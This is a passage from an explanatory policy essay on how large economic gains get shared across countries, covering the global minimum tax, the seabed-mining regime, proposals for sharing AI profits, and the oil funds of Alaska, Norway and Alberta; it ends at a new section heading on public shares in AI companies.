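In October 2021, 136 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax for corporate groups with yearly revenue above €750 million. Suppose such a group earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays $50 million there, $100 million less than the minimum. Three rules, applied in the order described by the accounting network RSM, determine who may collect the missing $100 million.

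1. The low-tax country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its parent company can collect it from the parent. The official name for this is the income inclusion rule.
3. If the parent's country doesn't collect it either, other countries where the group operates can, usually by refusing tax deductions to its local subsidiaries. This backstop is the undertaxed profits rule.

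The table shows the result of each choice, in millions of dollars.

| What governments do | Company pays | Low-tax country gets | Other countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts the rules | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the parent's country collects | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Only the backstop countries collect | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| The low-tax country collects | 150 | 150 | 0 |

Once any other country is ready to collect the tax, the company pays $150 million whatever the low-tax country does. Refusing to join would only send $100 million to a foreign treasury, so the low-tax country does best by collecting the money itself. A small part of what a data centre earns is exempt, because the rules exclude a modest return on payroll and physical assets.

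The low-tax country may still lose from the scheme. If a group used to save $200 million by moving $1 billion of profit out of a country with a 25% rate, it now saves only $100 million. If moving the profit costs $120 million, the group stops doing it, and the low-tax country loses its $50 million in tax. Staying out wouldn't prevent this, because the group would save only $100 million either way.

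### Joining while others stay out

Unlike most treaties, the backstop becomes more attractive to adopt as more countries stay out. The countries that adopt it divide the missing tax according to each one's share of the group's employees and physical property, and countries without the rule don't count. Suppose the missing tax is $100 million and Japan has three times as much of the group's staff and property as France. If both adopt the backstop, Japan collects $75 million and France $25 million. If Japan stays out, France can claim the whole $100 million, as long as the group's French business is large enough to bear it.

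The parent company's country faces similar pressure. Before the backstop existed, a country that taxed its companies' foreign profits could expect some of them to move their headquarters abroad. Now moving saves a company little, because the countries where it does business can collect the tax anyway. The design therefore satisfies the participation constraint for nearly every country, provided that a few large ones start.

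It took ordinary bargaining to get those first countries to start. Tax laws in the European Union need every member's consent, and Hungary blocked this one until December 2022, when it lifted its veto in a wider deal that included money it wanted from the EU. Ireland, which had built its economy partly on a 12.5% rate, held out until the day before the 2021 agreement and joined only after negotiators changed "at least 15%" to "15%".

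### What the tax has brought in

More than 50 countries had put at least one of the minimum tax's rules into law by 2025, most of them starting in 2024 or 2025. The first returns under the tax, officially called Pillar Two, were due in mid-2026. *Analysis of the First Global Pillar Two Filing Season Reveals the Scale* (Bramwell, 2026) describes one tax software company's review of filings in 34 jurisdictions. In 2024 the OECD estimated that the tax would raise between $155 billion and $192 billion a year worldwide, or 6.5% to 8.1% of all corporate tax, but that was before the United States won its exemption.

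The low-tax countries have behaved as the design predicts. Ireland expects its top-up tax to bring in €5 billion in 2027, about €900 per resident, and €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains. Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10% of multinational companies were leaving because of the higher tax.

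It is harder to establish whether companies pay more in total. A country can collect the top-up and hand much of it back as a subsidy. The rules count a tax credit paid in cash as extra income for the company, not as a cut in its tax. Suppose a company earns $1 billion, pays $150 million in tax and receives a $100 million credit. Its tax is now 13.6% of $1.1 billion, so it owes a top-up of $15 million. After the credit, it has paid $65 million, or 6.5% of what it earned. Countries can therefore keep competing, but it costs them cash that voters can see in the budget. Speck asks whether the tax will set off another race of this kind, and quotes John Vella of Oxford's Centre for Business Taxation, who expects companies to wait before they respond.

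### The American exemption

Given the design's incentives, the United States should have joined. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated in 2023 that if the rest of the world adopted the rules and the United States did not, the country would lose $122 billion over ten years. Adopting them too would cut the loss to about $57 billion. But a powerful country has choices beyond those the designers had in mind, which are the only ones listed in the table above.

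On his first day in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill whose Section 899 would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries that applied the backstop to American groups, by 5 percentage points a year up to a maximum of 20. If a country could collect $2 billion a year from American groups and its residents earned $40 billion a year in the United States, Section 899 would have cost those residents $2 billion in the first year and $8 billion in the fourth, so the country would have done better not to apply the backstop to those groups.

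The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, reached an understanding in late June 2025, and Congress dropped Section 899. Working out the details took another six months. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 countries and territories had agreed to the side-by-side system, and RSM notes that only the United States qualified for it on that date. Groups with an American parent are exempt from the parent-country rule and the backstop for financial years that begin in 2026 or later, but they still owe domestic top-ups (EY 2026). The stated reason is that American law already taxes companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Grant Thornton's *Taxwriters cheer OECD Pillar 2 deal but will watch implementation* (2026) reports that Republican tax leaders praised the deal.

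The exemption was in force at the end of 2026, but the domestic top-up, the part of the minimum tax that depends least on other countries' cooperation, remained in place. American tax law helps explain why. From 2026 the United States taxes its companies' foreign profits at 12.6% and gives a credit for 90% of the tax they pay abroad. It pools the profits from all countries, so high taxes in one country can cancel the American tax on low-taxed profits in another. The table gives the tax on the same $1 billion, in millions of dollars, for two American groups, one with no other foreign profits and one that also earns $1 billion in Germany and pays 25% there.

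| Group and local rule | Low-tax country gets | United States gets | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other profits, no top-up | 50 | 81 | 131 |
| No other profits, top-up | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Also profits in Germany, no top-up | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Also profits in Germany, top-up | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The top-up costs the first group little, since the American treasury pays $81 million of the $100 million. The second group pays all of it, and can now escape by moving the profit to a low-tax country with no top-up, a move the original rules would have made pointless. The low-tax country should still keep its top-up as long as the chance of losing the company is below two in three, because a one-in-three chance of collecting $150 million is worth $50 million, the amount it would collect without the top-up. Guernsey's experience suggests that the chance of losing the company is much lower than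 that, though it could rise if a rival offered American companies a home without a top-up.

### What remains for taxing American AI companies

An AI company with an American parent pays at least 15% on profits it books in Ireland or any other country with a domestic top-up tax. Elsewhere abroad, only American law sets a minimum. Suppose the company also earns $100 billion in the United States and pays 10% on it, as defined by the minimum tax rules. Under the original rules, other countries where it has offices could have collected the missing $5 billion between them. Now they can collect none of it, and the tax on those profits depends entirely on Congress.

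The minimum tax also never shared out profits according to where a company's customers live. A companion plan, Pillar One, would have done some of that for the world's largest and most profitable companies, by letting the countries where their customers are tax a quarter of each company's profits above 10% of its revenue. For a company with $300 billion of revenue and $150 billion of profit, $30 billion would have been reassigned, and those countries would have collected $7.5 billion at a 25% tax rate.

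The treaty for that plan could take effect only if countries holding at least 600 of 999 votes ratified it. Its drafters distributed the votes according to where the affected companies have their headquarters. The United States held 486, enough to block the treaty on its own, and never ratified it. Both plans came from the same negotiation, but only the one that could start without American consent has raised money.

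Some governments taxed digital sales on their own. Canada was due to collect the first payments of a 3% digital services tax on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada withdrew it two days later. Canada had expected it to raise about C$7 billion over five years, a small sum compared with its trade with the United States. Countries have since asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, but they haven't agreed on what to do about American retaliation.

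### The common heritage of mankind

The deep seabed was once expected to yield enormous new wealth that nobody yet owned, much as advanced AI is now. Potato-sized nodules rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the ocean floor, mostly far from any country's waters. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, urged governments to treat them as common property before anyone learned to mine them. In December 1970 the General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters to be the "common heritage of mankind" by 108 votes to none, with the United States in favour and 14 countries abstaining.

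The 1982 convention turned the principle into rules. An International Seabed Authority would license mining, and a company that applied for a site would have to offer two of equal value. The Authority would keep one for poorer countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Rich countries would help to finance the Enterprise, and private miners would have to sell it their technology on fair terms. The convention also limited production, to protect countries that mine the same metals on land. A miner could choose to pay the Authority 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that.

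The countries most able to mine had the least reason to accept this. The United States, under President Ronald Reagan, voted against the convention in 1982 and refused to sign it, and Britain and West Germany did not sign either. Each had passed its own law to license seabed mining, and they agreed to respect one another's claims, which gave them an alternative to the convention. The American law, passed in 1980, included a tax of about 0.75% of the metals' value for a fund to share with other countries. That tax expired in 1990, before any company had mined anything.

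### A weaker agreement before any mining

By 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect the next year, but nearly all of them were developing countries. They would have controlled a generous system for sharing the income of companies outside it. In July 1994 they accepted a new agreement that removed most of what the industrial countries disliked. It dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits, the duty to finance the Enterprise and the fixed payments. Future payment rates were to be in line with those for mining on land. Groups of major consumers and investors could now block decisions in the Authority's council.

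Britain, Germany and Japan then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but its Senate has never approved it. The text kept the principle of sharing but lost the percentages that gave it value.

Neither side felt it was giving up much at the time, because metal prices had fallen and commercial mining looked decades away. Promises to share distant gains are easy to make for the same reason, as the windfall clause illustrates, but they are also easy to give up. The countries that would have received the money had no income from it to defend.

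The Authority still hasn't settled what miners will pay. ENB's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), from a bulletin that covers United Nations negotiations, lists royalties and benefit-sharing among the many matters still under discussion after the July session. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that talks will continue into 2027 and that the Authority has authorised no commercial mining. Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations* reports that the Authority's council agreed in principle on an equalization mechanism in March 2026. The mechanism is meant to make miners that pay little tax at home pay more to the Authority, which is close to a minimum tax for the seabed.

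The sums may be small in any case. Suppose a dozen mines each sold $2 billion of metal a year and paid a 6% royalty, which is within the range negotiators have considered. The Authority would receive $1.44 billion a year, or about 18 cents for each person alive, before compensating countries that mine on land. ENB reports that some delegates already worry there will be too little to share. It also reports that 49 of the Authority's members are at least two years behind on their membership fees, and that six of those have never paid.

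### Mining under American law

On 24 April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under the 1980 law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. Other subsidiaries of the company hold exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Applications under the American law cover about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise, an area nearly the size of Austria. A company that mined under that law would owe the Authority no royalty.

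The Authority's response shows how little it can do. In January 2026 its secretary-general asked 21 contractors whether they had done anything that might break their contracts, and all said they had not. The Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries then asked an international court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, to halt the inquiry. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls these the first contentious cases before the chamber. On 18 July the judges told the Authority to give the two companies more information about its procedures, and told both sides not to make the dispute worse.

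During the same July session, the council extended the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract. Several governments said the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace argued that data the subsidiaries had collected under the Authority's contracts had informed the American application, so the Authority was extending the contract of a company group that it suspected of bypassing it. Members agreed that the situation was grave but could not agree to ask the chamber for an opinion on mining outside the convention.

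The American process moved faster. By the end of September the US ocean agency had certified the company's application for an exploration licence, and two conservation groups sued over the lack of public documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on the licence and a mining permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The exploration leases that the Trump administration awarded later that month are separate, because they cover American federal waters (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

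The regime does have one untested means of enforcement. The convention forbids its members to recognise claims to seabed minerals made outside its rules, and The Metals Company relies on suppliers in member countries, including Allseas, the Swiss-based firm that fitted out its mining ship. Switzerland could forbid Allseas to take part, but it would lose the business and gain at most 18 cents per person, and a ship from elsewhere might do the work. The other members would get the same benefit without giving up anything.

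### Who could punish a country that kept the gains

A country that enforces the minimum tax by applying the backstop collects money that would otherwise go elsewhere, so it has a reason to do its part even without loyalty to the agreement. A country that enforces the seabed rules bears the burden itself, while the benefits are spread about equally among all the others. Whether a plan to share AI gains across borders is kept will depend heavily on which of these two agreements it resembles.

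If the United States, or any other country with the leading AI companies, decided to keep the gains, other countries could refuse to buy its AI. But if AI added 5% to a country's income and a fair share of the profits would add 0.5%, a boycott would cost that country ten times as much each year as it hoped to gain. So the threat would be hard to believe, and it would weaken as AI became more useful.

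A few countries could withhold something the leader needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. But both would lose their best customers, and Taiwan depends on American support for its defence. Governments could also seize American property. Americans own roughly $40 trillion of assets abroad, but foreigners own more than $60 trillion in the United States and would have more to lose if the United States retaliated.

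That leaves taxes on AI sales. Each government can collect these on sales to customers in its own country and keep the revenue. The danger is retaliation, as Canada found, and a single mid-sized country will probably give way. The European Union, Japan, India and Brazil would be harder to punish if they acted together. Their agreement could copy the minimum tax's backstop by letting any member collect tax that another member left uncollected for fear of retaliation. Nobody has tried this against the United States, and the G7 chose to settle in 2025 over much smaller sums than AI might produce.

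### Plans for sharing AI gains worldwide

A company can pledge money to all of humanity without asking any government, but its home government can still take the money first. In the earlier example, a company that earns 2% of gross world product owes $251 billion a year. That is about $31 each if shared equally among 8.2 billion people, or about $740 each if shared among Americans alone. An American politician who proposed to keep the money at home would be offering every voter about $700 more a year, and the people who lost out couldn't vote against it. Congress could do this with an ordinary tax without breaking any treaty. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested replacing the pledge with a suitable tax to spare companies from paying twice, but that would also keep the money at home unless the government sent the tax revenue abroad.

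In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposed a different route, in which companies would develop advanced AI under close government oversight and people and governments everywhere could buy their shares. He compares this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and with a joint international laboratory. His model would need fewer new institutions than either, because company law and stock markets already exist. Companies would have a reason to join because they would get capital when they need it, and foreigners because they would get a claim on later profits.

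A foreign shareholder's claim is only as safe as the host country's treatment of foreign owners. The United States already withholds up to 30% of dividends paid to foreigners, unless a tax treaty sets a lower rate. The House has also voted for Section 899, which would have added up to 20 percentage points for investors from some countries, even though open investment is meant to include them.

The main restraint on a host country today is its need for foreign money. The American government borrows heavily from abroad, and taking money from foreign shareholders would make that borrowing more expensive. But in Myerson's model, a ruler becomes less trustworthy the better off he would be without investors, and a country with very profitable AI might no longer need foreign money. Foreign shareholders would be safest if Americans held the same shares under the same rules, because the host country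 could then hurt them only by also hurting its own voters.

Open investment also benefits only those who can afford to buy shares. If a government with 20 million citizens spent $50 per citizen on OpenAI shares, it would own about 0.12% of the company at its June valuation of $852 billion. If OpenAI's value then rose tenfold, each citizen's stake would be worth $500, which is a good return for a poor country but would change the division of wealth little.

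Other proposals would share AI itself. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, distinguishes between sharing resources such as compute, widening access to AI systems, and transferring part of the financial proceeds. The reasons it lists for why a country might share include geopolitical aims, as well as economic development and helping other countries control their own technology.

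Those aims affect whether the sharing would last. A leading country may give others access because it wants them to adopt its safety rules, supply minerals or avoid a rival's systems. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is this kind of exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and receive a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The bargain has held for most members partly because each side has something to withhold.

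Access costs little to give, since a company can serve one more country without building another model, but it is also easy to cut off. A country that relied on American AI for its hospitals and tax office would be in a weak position to demand more. Downloaded model weights are much safer because nobody can take them back, though they go out of date and the country still needs its own computers to run them. Cash is the hardest to obtain, because the giver loses a dollar for each dollar it sends and usually gets only gratitude in return.

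In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to enforce international safety rules for AI, which a sharing agreement could borrow. An international body would certify countries, and members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. This would put pressure on countries that want to export, and would be a much stronger measure than the Authority's letter to its contractors. But importers would pay more, so each member would be tempted to make exceptions. A tariff would hold up better than a ban, because the government charging it would keep the revenue.

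Even a self-enforcing plan would send most of the money to countries with large markets. Low-income countries have about 9% of the world's people and less than 1% of its income. If governments taxed AI where the customers are, these countries would collect less than 1% of the revenue and have no way to punish others for keeping the rest. They would depend on richer governments to pass some of the money on. Richer governments have made a similar promise before. In 1970, when the General Assembly declared the seabed a common heritage, it also set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. In 2024 the main donors gave an average of 0.33%, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the target.

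## Oil funds in Alaska, Norway and Alberta

Even after a government has collected the money, it still has to keep from spending it. Alaska, Norway and the Canadian province of Alberta all had sudden, large incomes from oil, and each saved part of the money in a public fund. Alaska pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its fund. Norway uses its fund to help pay for public services. Alberta started its fund in the same year as Alaska, but it never paid a regular dividend and stopped making deposits after eleven years.

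Alaskans have mostly defended their yearly dividend rather than the fund that pays it, and since 2016 they have not been able to protect the dividend's size. Jay Hammond, the governor who proposed the fund, hoped the dividend would protect the fund, and the fund's admirers often say that it does. They argue that people who receive a payment every autumn will vote against politicians who raid the fund. This would address the problem Olson described, in which millions of people each have too little at stake to fight.

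### How the Alaska Permanent Fund works

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, and the state spent the money within a few years. In 1976, with a pipeline nearly finished, voters amended the state constitution to save part of the next windfall. At least 25% of the state's royalties and similar mineral income must go into the Permanent Fund, and the state may use the principal (the money deposited) only for investments that earn income. The Alaska Supreme Court confirmed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that spending the principal would require another constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of both legislative chambers and a majority of voters.

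The fund's income has much weaker protection. The amendment sends this income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". In 1980 lawmakers abolished the state income tax and passed a dividend that would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck it down for treating newer residents unequally, so the state switched to equal payments. The first, of $1,000 each, went out in 1982.

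An ordinary law sets the formula for the dividend. The fund's managers add up its net income for the last five years and take 21% of the total. The state divides half of that equally among eligible residents, including children. If the fund earned $5 billion in each of the five years, 21% of the $25 billion total would be $5.25 billion, and half of that would give 625,000 residents $4,200 each. By 2024 Alaska had paid out $31.3 billion in dividends, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

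### From the 1999 vote to the 2016 veto

The first serious test came when oil fell to around $10 a barrel in the winter of 1998–99. In September 1999, Alaska asked voters whether it could use part of the fund's earnings to balance its budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83% said no. The vote was advisory, but for most of the next two decades lawmakers did not use the earnings to balance the budget. This is the best evidence that the dividend leads voters to defend the fund, though oil prices soon recovered, which also reduced the state's need for the money.

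The price of oil fell again, from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016. That spring the legislature approved a dividend transfer of about $1.36 billion, as the formula required, but Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $696 million without asking the voters. An override required 45 of the 60 legislators, so 16 were enough to sustain the veto. The legislature met in July but did not vote on an override.

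One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed dividends to be paid automatically, without a yearly decision that a governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in August 2017 that the amendment exempted only money going into the fund, and that money coming out needs an annual appropriation like any other spending, regardless of the dividend formula. Bill Wielechowski, the serving senator, concluded that governors and legislatures could now ignore the dividend law, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*.

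They have ignored it every year since. The table sets the formula amount per person beside the payment, in dollars, for six years.

| Year | Formula amount | Paid | Share of formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,052 | 1,022 | 50% |
| 2017 | 2,350 | 1,100 | 47% |
| 2020 | 3,200 | 992 | 31% |
| 2024 | 3,640 | 1,702 | 47% |
| 2025 | 3,890 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | 3,650 | 1,200 | 33% |

The formula amount for 2016 comes from an opinion column in the Alaska Watchman (2026), and the 2017 amount from Alaska Dispatch News' *How much would your PFD have been if Alaska weren't broke* (2017). The 2020 amount is the total in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Fund Financial History & Projections* (2020) divided by the number of recipients, which slightly overstates the payment. The 2024 figure follows from the shortfall calculated in *Brad Keithley's Chart of the Week*. The last two figures are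 the governor's estimates, as reported by NASBO, the association of state budget officers, and by Petroleum News.

For the years missing from the table, Alaska's dividend per person was $1,600 in 2018, $1,606 in 2019, $1,114 in 2021, $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023. Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?* argues that dividends now rise in election years. Since 2017 they have averaged about $1,760 in election years and $1,230 in other years, but most of that gap comes from the 2022 payment, which followed a surge in oil prices. Without 2022, the election-year average is about $1,370.

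### Why angry voters did not restore the formula

Voters punished the cut. Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising full dividends. The legislature still paid about half the formula amount the next year. When Dunleavy vetoed spending on the university and other services in 2019, his opponents began a campaign to recall him. People who want a larger dividend also use schools, ferries and hospitals, which have their own defenders.

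The budget process also favours cuts. A governor can reduce the dividend that lawmakers approve but cannot raise it, so a full payment needs the House, the Senate and the governor to agree. In the 2026 round, Dunleavy asked for $3,650 per person. A House committee's first draft contained no dividend (KMXT, *The Alaska House's draft budget has no PFD*, 2026). Lawmakers settled on $1,000, plus $200 from unexpected oil revenue during the Iran war (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026).

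Many families would have lost less from an income tax than from the dividend cut. The 2026 payment was $2,450 below the formula, which saved the state about $1.5 billion. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* estimates that a 3% income tax with no exemptions would raise at most about $1 billion, so replacing the cut would take a rate of at least 4.5%. At that rate, a family of four with an income of $100,000 would have paid about $4,500 in tax, but it lost $9,800 in dividends. The tax would cost more than the cut only for families of four with incomes above roughly $218,000 and single people with incomes above about $54,000. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, also objects that the cuts fall hardest on middle- and lower-income families. But lawmakers can cut the dividend by writing a smaller number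 in the budget, while a tax needs a new law, which politicians do not want to propose in the only state without a broad-based tax.

Alaskans have kept receiving a dividend, and in six of the eleven years from 2016 to 2026 the basic amount was between $992 and $1,114. Voters seem to defend a round number like $1,000 better than a formula, because it is easier to notice and remember. Much of the cut in the dividend's value then comes from inflation, since the first $1,000 payment, in 1982, would be worth more than $3,000 today.

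### Norway

Norway passed the law for its oil fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. The state's entire net income from oil and gas goes into the fund, which invests only outside Norway. By the end of 2025 it held more than $2 trillion. Parliament transfers money from the fund to the government budget, where it covers about a quarter of spending, and Norwegians receive no personal dividend.

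Under a rule adopted in 2001, these transfers should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the fund keeps its value. The government first put that return at 4% a year and lowered it to 3% in 2017. The rule allows higher spending in bad years, and Norway exceeded the guideline after the 2008 financial crisis and during the 2020 pandemic, then returned below it.

Norway's fund has surprisingly little legal protection, since the spending rule is a guideline and a simple majority in parliament could vote to spend the whole fund. Political agreement has protected it instead. The Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more oil money, but when it entered government in 2013 it accepted the rule, and its own finance minister lowered the rate to 3%. The ban on domestic investment, partly meant to stop oil money from overheating a small economy, also helps because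 it means that no Norwegian company, town or trade union can lobby the fund for an investment.

### Alberta

Peter Lougheed's government created the Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976 and promised it 30% of the province's income from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources. An ordinary law set that share, and the government cut it to 15% in the early 1980s. In 1987, after oil prices collapsed, the government stopped the deposits. It also began spending the fund's investment income in the 1980s. Some of the principal went into projects in Alberta, including hospitals, parks and irrigation, which served residents but earned the fund nothing.

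Deposits resumed briefly in the boom of the mid-2000s and then stopped again. In early 2006 Alberta sent every resident a one-time payment of C$400 from its budget surplus. The fund grew from about C$12.7 billion in 1987 to just over C$14 billion in 2010, but prices rose by about 70%, so it lost roughly a third of its purchasing power. Recent governments have let it keep its earnings, and in 2025 it reached about C$30 billion.

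| | Alaska | Norway | Alberta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund size | $91.9 billion (June 2026) | about $2.1 trillion (end of 2025) | about $21 billion (2025) |
| Per resident | $124,000 | $375,000 | $4,300 |
| Deposits | At least 25% of mineral royalties, fixed in the constitution | All of the state's net oil income, under an ordinary law | 30%, then 15%, then none from 1987, with a few later deposits |
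| Yearly withdrawals | 5% of average value since mid-2021 | About 3% over time | Most of the income for decades |
| Personal dividend | Yes | No | No |

The figure for Alaska comes from Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

### How much the dividend explains

Alaska and Alberta both began saving in 1976, but only Alaska pays a dividend and only Alaska has a large fund. The dividend isn't needed to explain much of that difference, because Alaska also wrote its deposits into the constitution. Voters approved that amendment six years before anyone received a payment. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, Alberta's lawmakers stopped their deposits, which Alaska's lawmakers could not have done.

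Norway is even harder for the theory to explain, because it has the most savings per person and pays no dividend. It also has far more oil income to save. In 2024 its government received roughly $12,000 per resident from oil and gas, about four times what Alberta collected per resident. The Norwegian government taxes oil profits at 78% and owns large stakes in the fields. Norwegians also pay high taxes, so their government could fund most services without oil money. Alberta has no provincial sales tax and used its royalties to keep other taxes low, which left its budget dependent on them. Alaska relied on oil money to keep taxes low even more than Alberta did.

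Party politics differed too. One party governed Alberta from 1971 to 2015, so it could weaken its own rule for the fund without much fear of the opposition. Norway's governments are usually coalitions or minorities, and a party that broke the rule would invite its rivals to do the same. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of all these differences, and Alaska did not adopt its dividend at random.

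Alaska's own history is more informative than the comparison between the funds. The dividend probably protected the fund's earnings from ordinary spending before 2016, and the 1999 vote is hard to explain otherwise. Alberta's government spent its fund's earnings over the same years with little resistance. Even in the 2017 case, the state's lawyers argued that Alaska treats these earnings differently from other revenue because of public expectations.

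Dividend recipients help defend the fund, but they can also threaten it. A recipient who plans to leave Alaska or needs the money now gains from a larger payment this year, even if the fund shrinks. After record investment returns in 2021, Dunleavy and some Republican legislators pressed for an extra dividend that would have exceeded the yearly limit on withdrawals, according to the Juneau Empire's *Permanent Fund earnings were record breaking but annual draws are average*. Legislative leaders held no meetings on the proposal.

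### Principal, withdrawals and payments

An oil fund's principal, withdrawal rule and payments to individuals can each survive while another fails. In Alaska the principal has survived best because the constitution bars lawmakers from spending it, but this doesn't protect it from inflation. The fund earned $8.2 billion in the year to June 2026, and the state moved none of it into the principal for the second year running, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). At 2.5% inflation, two years without a transfer reduce the principal's purchasing power by about 5%. Lawmakers had added an extra $4 billion to the principal in each of the 2020 and 2022 financial years, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Fund Financial History & Projections* (2023).

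The withdrawal rule, which dates from 2018, limits what the state may take each year to a percentage of the fund's average value over five years, at first 5.25% and now 5%. For the financial year that began in July 2026, the limit was $4.0 billion, about 64% of the state's unrestricted revenue. Averaging smooths the income. If the fund lost a fifth of its value in one year, the first withdrawal based partly on that year's value would be only about 4% smaller than if the fund had held steady.

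This rule and the dividend formula are both ordinary laws, but lawmakers have followed the rule and ignored the formula because the incentives differ. Breaking the formula frees money for this year's budget without reducing next year's. Overdrawing the fund would shrink the future income that pays for most of state government, and legislators expect to be writing those future budgets. People who want higher dividends and people who want better schools can also both accept a fixed total while disagreeing about how to split it. Paying the full formula dividend in 2026 would take about 60% of the withdrawal, and the rest would not cover the budget gap.

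The limit could still fail because the state can withdraw money only from the fund's earnings reserve, a separate account for realised income. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026) gives a 33% chance that this account will be too small for a full withdrawal at some point in the next ten years. Because the principal is protected, the state would then have to cut dividends or services, even though the fund as a whole would still be very large.

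Alaska protects the payment least, because the legislature must approve it every year and the governor can veto it. Dunleavy proposed putting the dividend in the constitution in 2019, but the legislature didn't pass the amendment. Lawmakers had good reason to refuse, since a guaranteed dividend would have removed their easiest way to close a deficit. Norway avoids the problem by not promising individual payments. Its citizens benefit through public services, which are harder to cut all at once, but the state doesn't owe any of them a specific sum.

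### Oil fields and AI companies

Income from a few AI companies would, like oil income, be large, sudden and unstable. In late 2025 Alaska's forecasters lowered their oil price forecast by $2.52 a barrel, cut their production forecast and raised their cost forecast. These changes reduced the year's expected revenue by $181 million, about $290 for each person who receives a dividend. A government that relied on three or four AI companies could lose far more when a competitor released a better model. Norway's method suits such income because it saves everything first and spends a small, steady share of the fund.

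Governments can charge for oil much more easily than for AI. Alaska owns the oil under state land, so it can demand a royalty as the seller, and no company can move the oil field elsewhere. Norway can tax oil profits at 78% for the same reason. AI companies belong to their shareholders and can shift profits or build abroad. The nearest equivalent to public oil is the public data that Vincent would tax, but few people feel they own it the way Alaskans feel they own their oil.

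The reason for saving AI income would also be less obvious. An oil field runs out, so saving turns a temporary income into a lasting one. AI income might grow for decades, and voters could fairly ask why they should save for descendants who will be much richer. The better argument would be that savings insure against the companies losing their lead or moving. But it is harder to win votes for insurance while profits are rising, and Alberta's government failed to keep saving even though everyone knew its oil was finite.

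Spreading the risk would also be difficult. Norway can sell oil and buy shares in companies around the world whose profits depend on many other things. AI companies already make up a large part of world stock markets, and NVIDIA, Microsoft and Apple are among the Norwegian fund's largest holdings. If a country paid AI taxes into such a fund, a slump in AI would cut both its tax revenue and the value of its savings.

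Another obstacle is the size of the fund a basic income would need. An American fund with as much per resident as Alaska's would hold about $42 trillion. If the government withdrew 5% a year and gave half of that money to individuals, each person would receive about $3,100 a year, roughly a quarter of the $12,000 basic income considered earlier. Leaving aside investment returns, it would take 57 years to build the fund even if it received all the current pre-tax profits of the five largest technology companies.

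Alaska's strongest protection, a constitutional amendment, would be hard to copy at the federal level, because amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A federal AI fund would therefore probably rest on an ordinary law, like Norway's, but without the cross-party agreement that has kept Norway's rule in place. The fund might still copy Norway's ban on investing at home, which gives domestic companies no reason to lobby it for money. A government that held shares in its own country's AI companies would not have that protection.

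## Public shares in AI companies

Alaska and Norway collect money from oil and buy shares with it. In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont all suggested instead that the American public directly own part of the AI companies. OpenAI discussed giving up 5% of its shares, while Sanders would take half of every large AI company.

### The proposals of 2026

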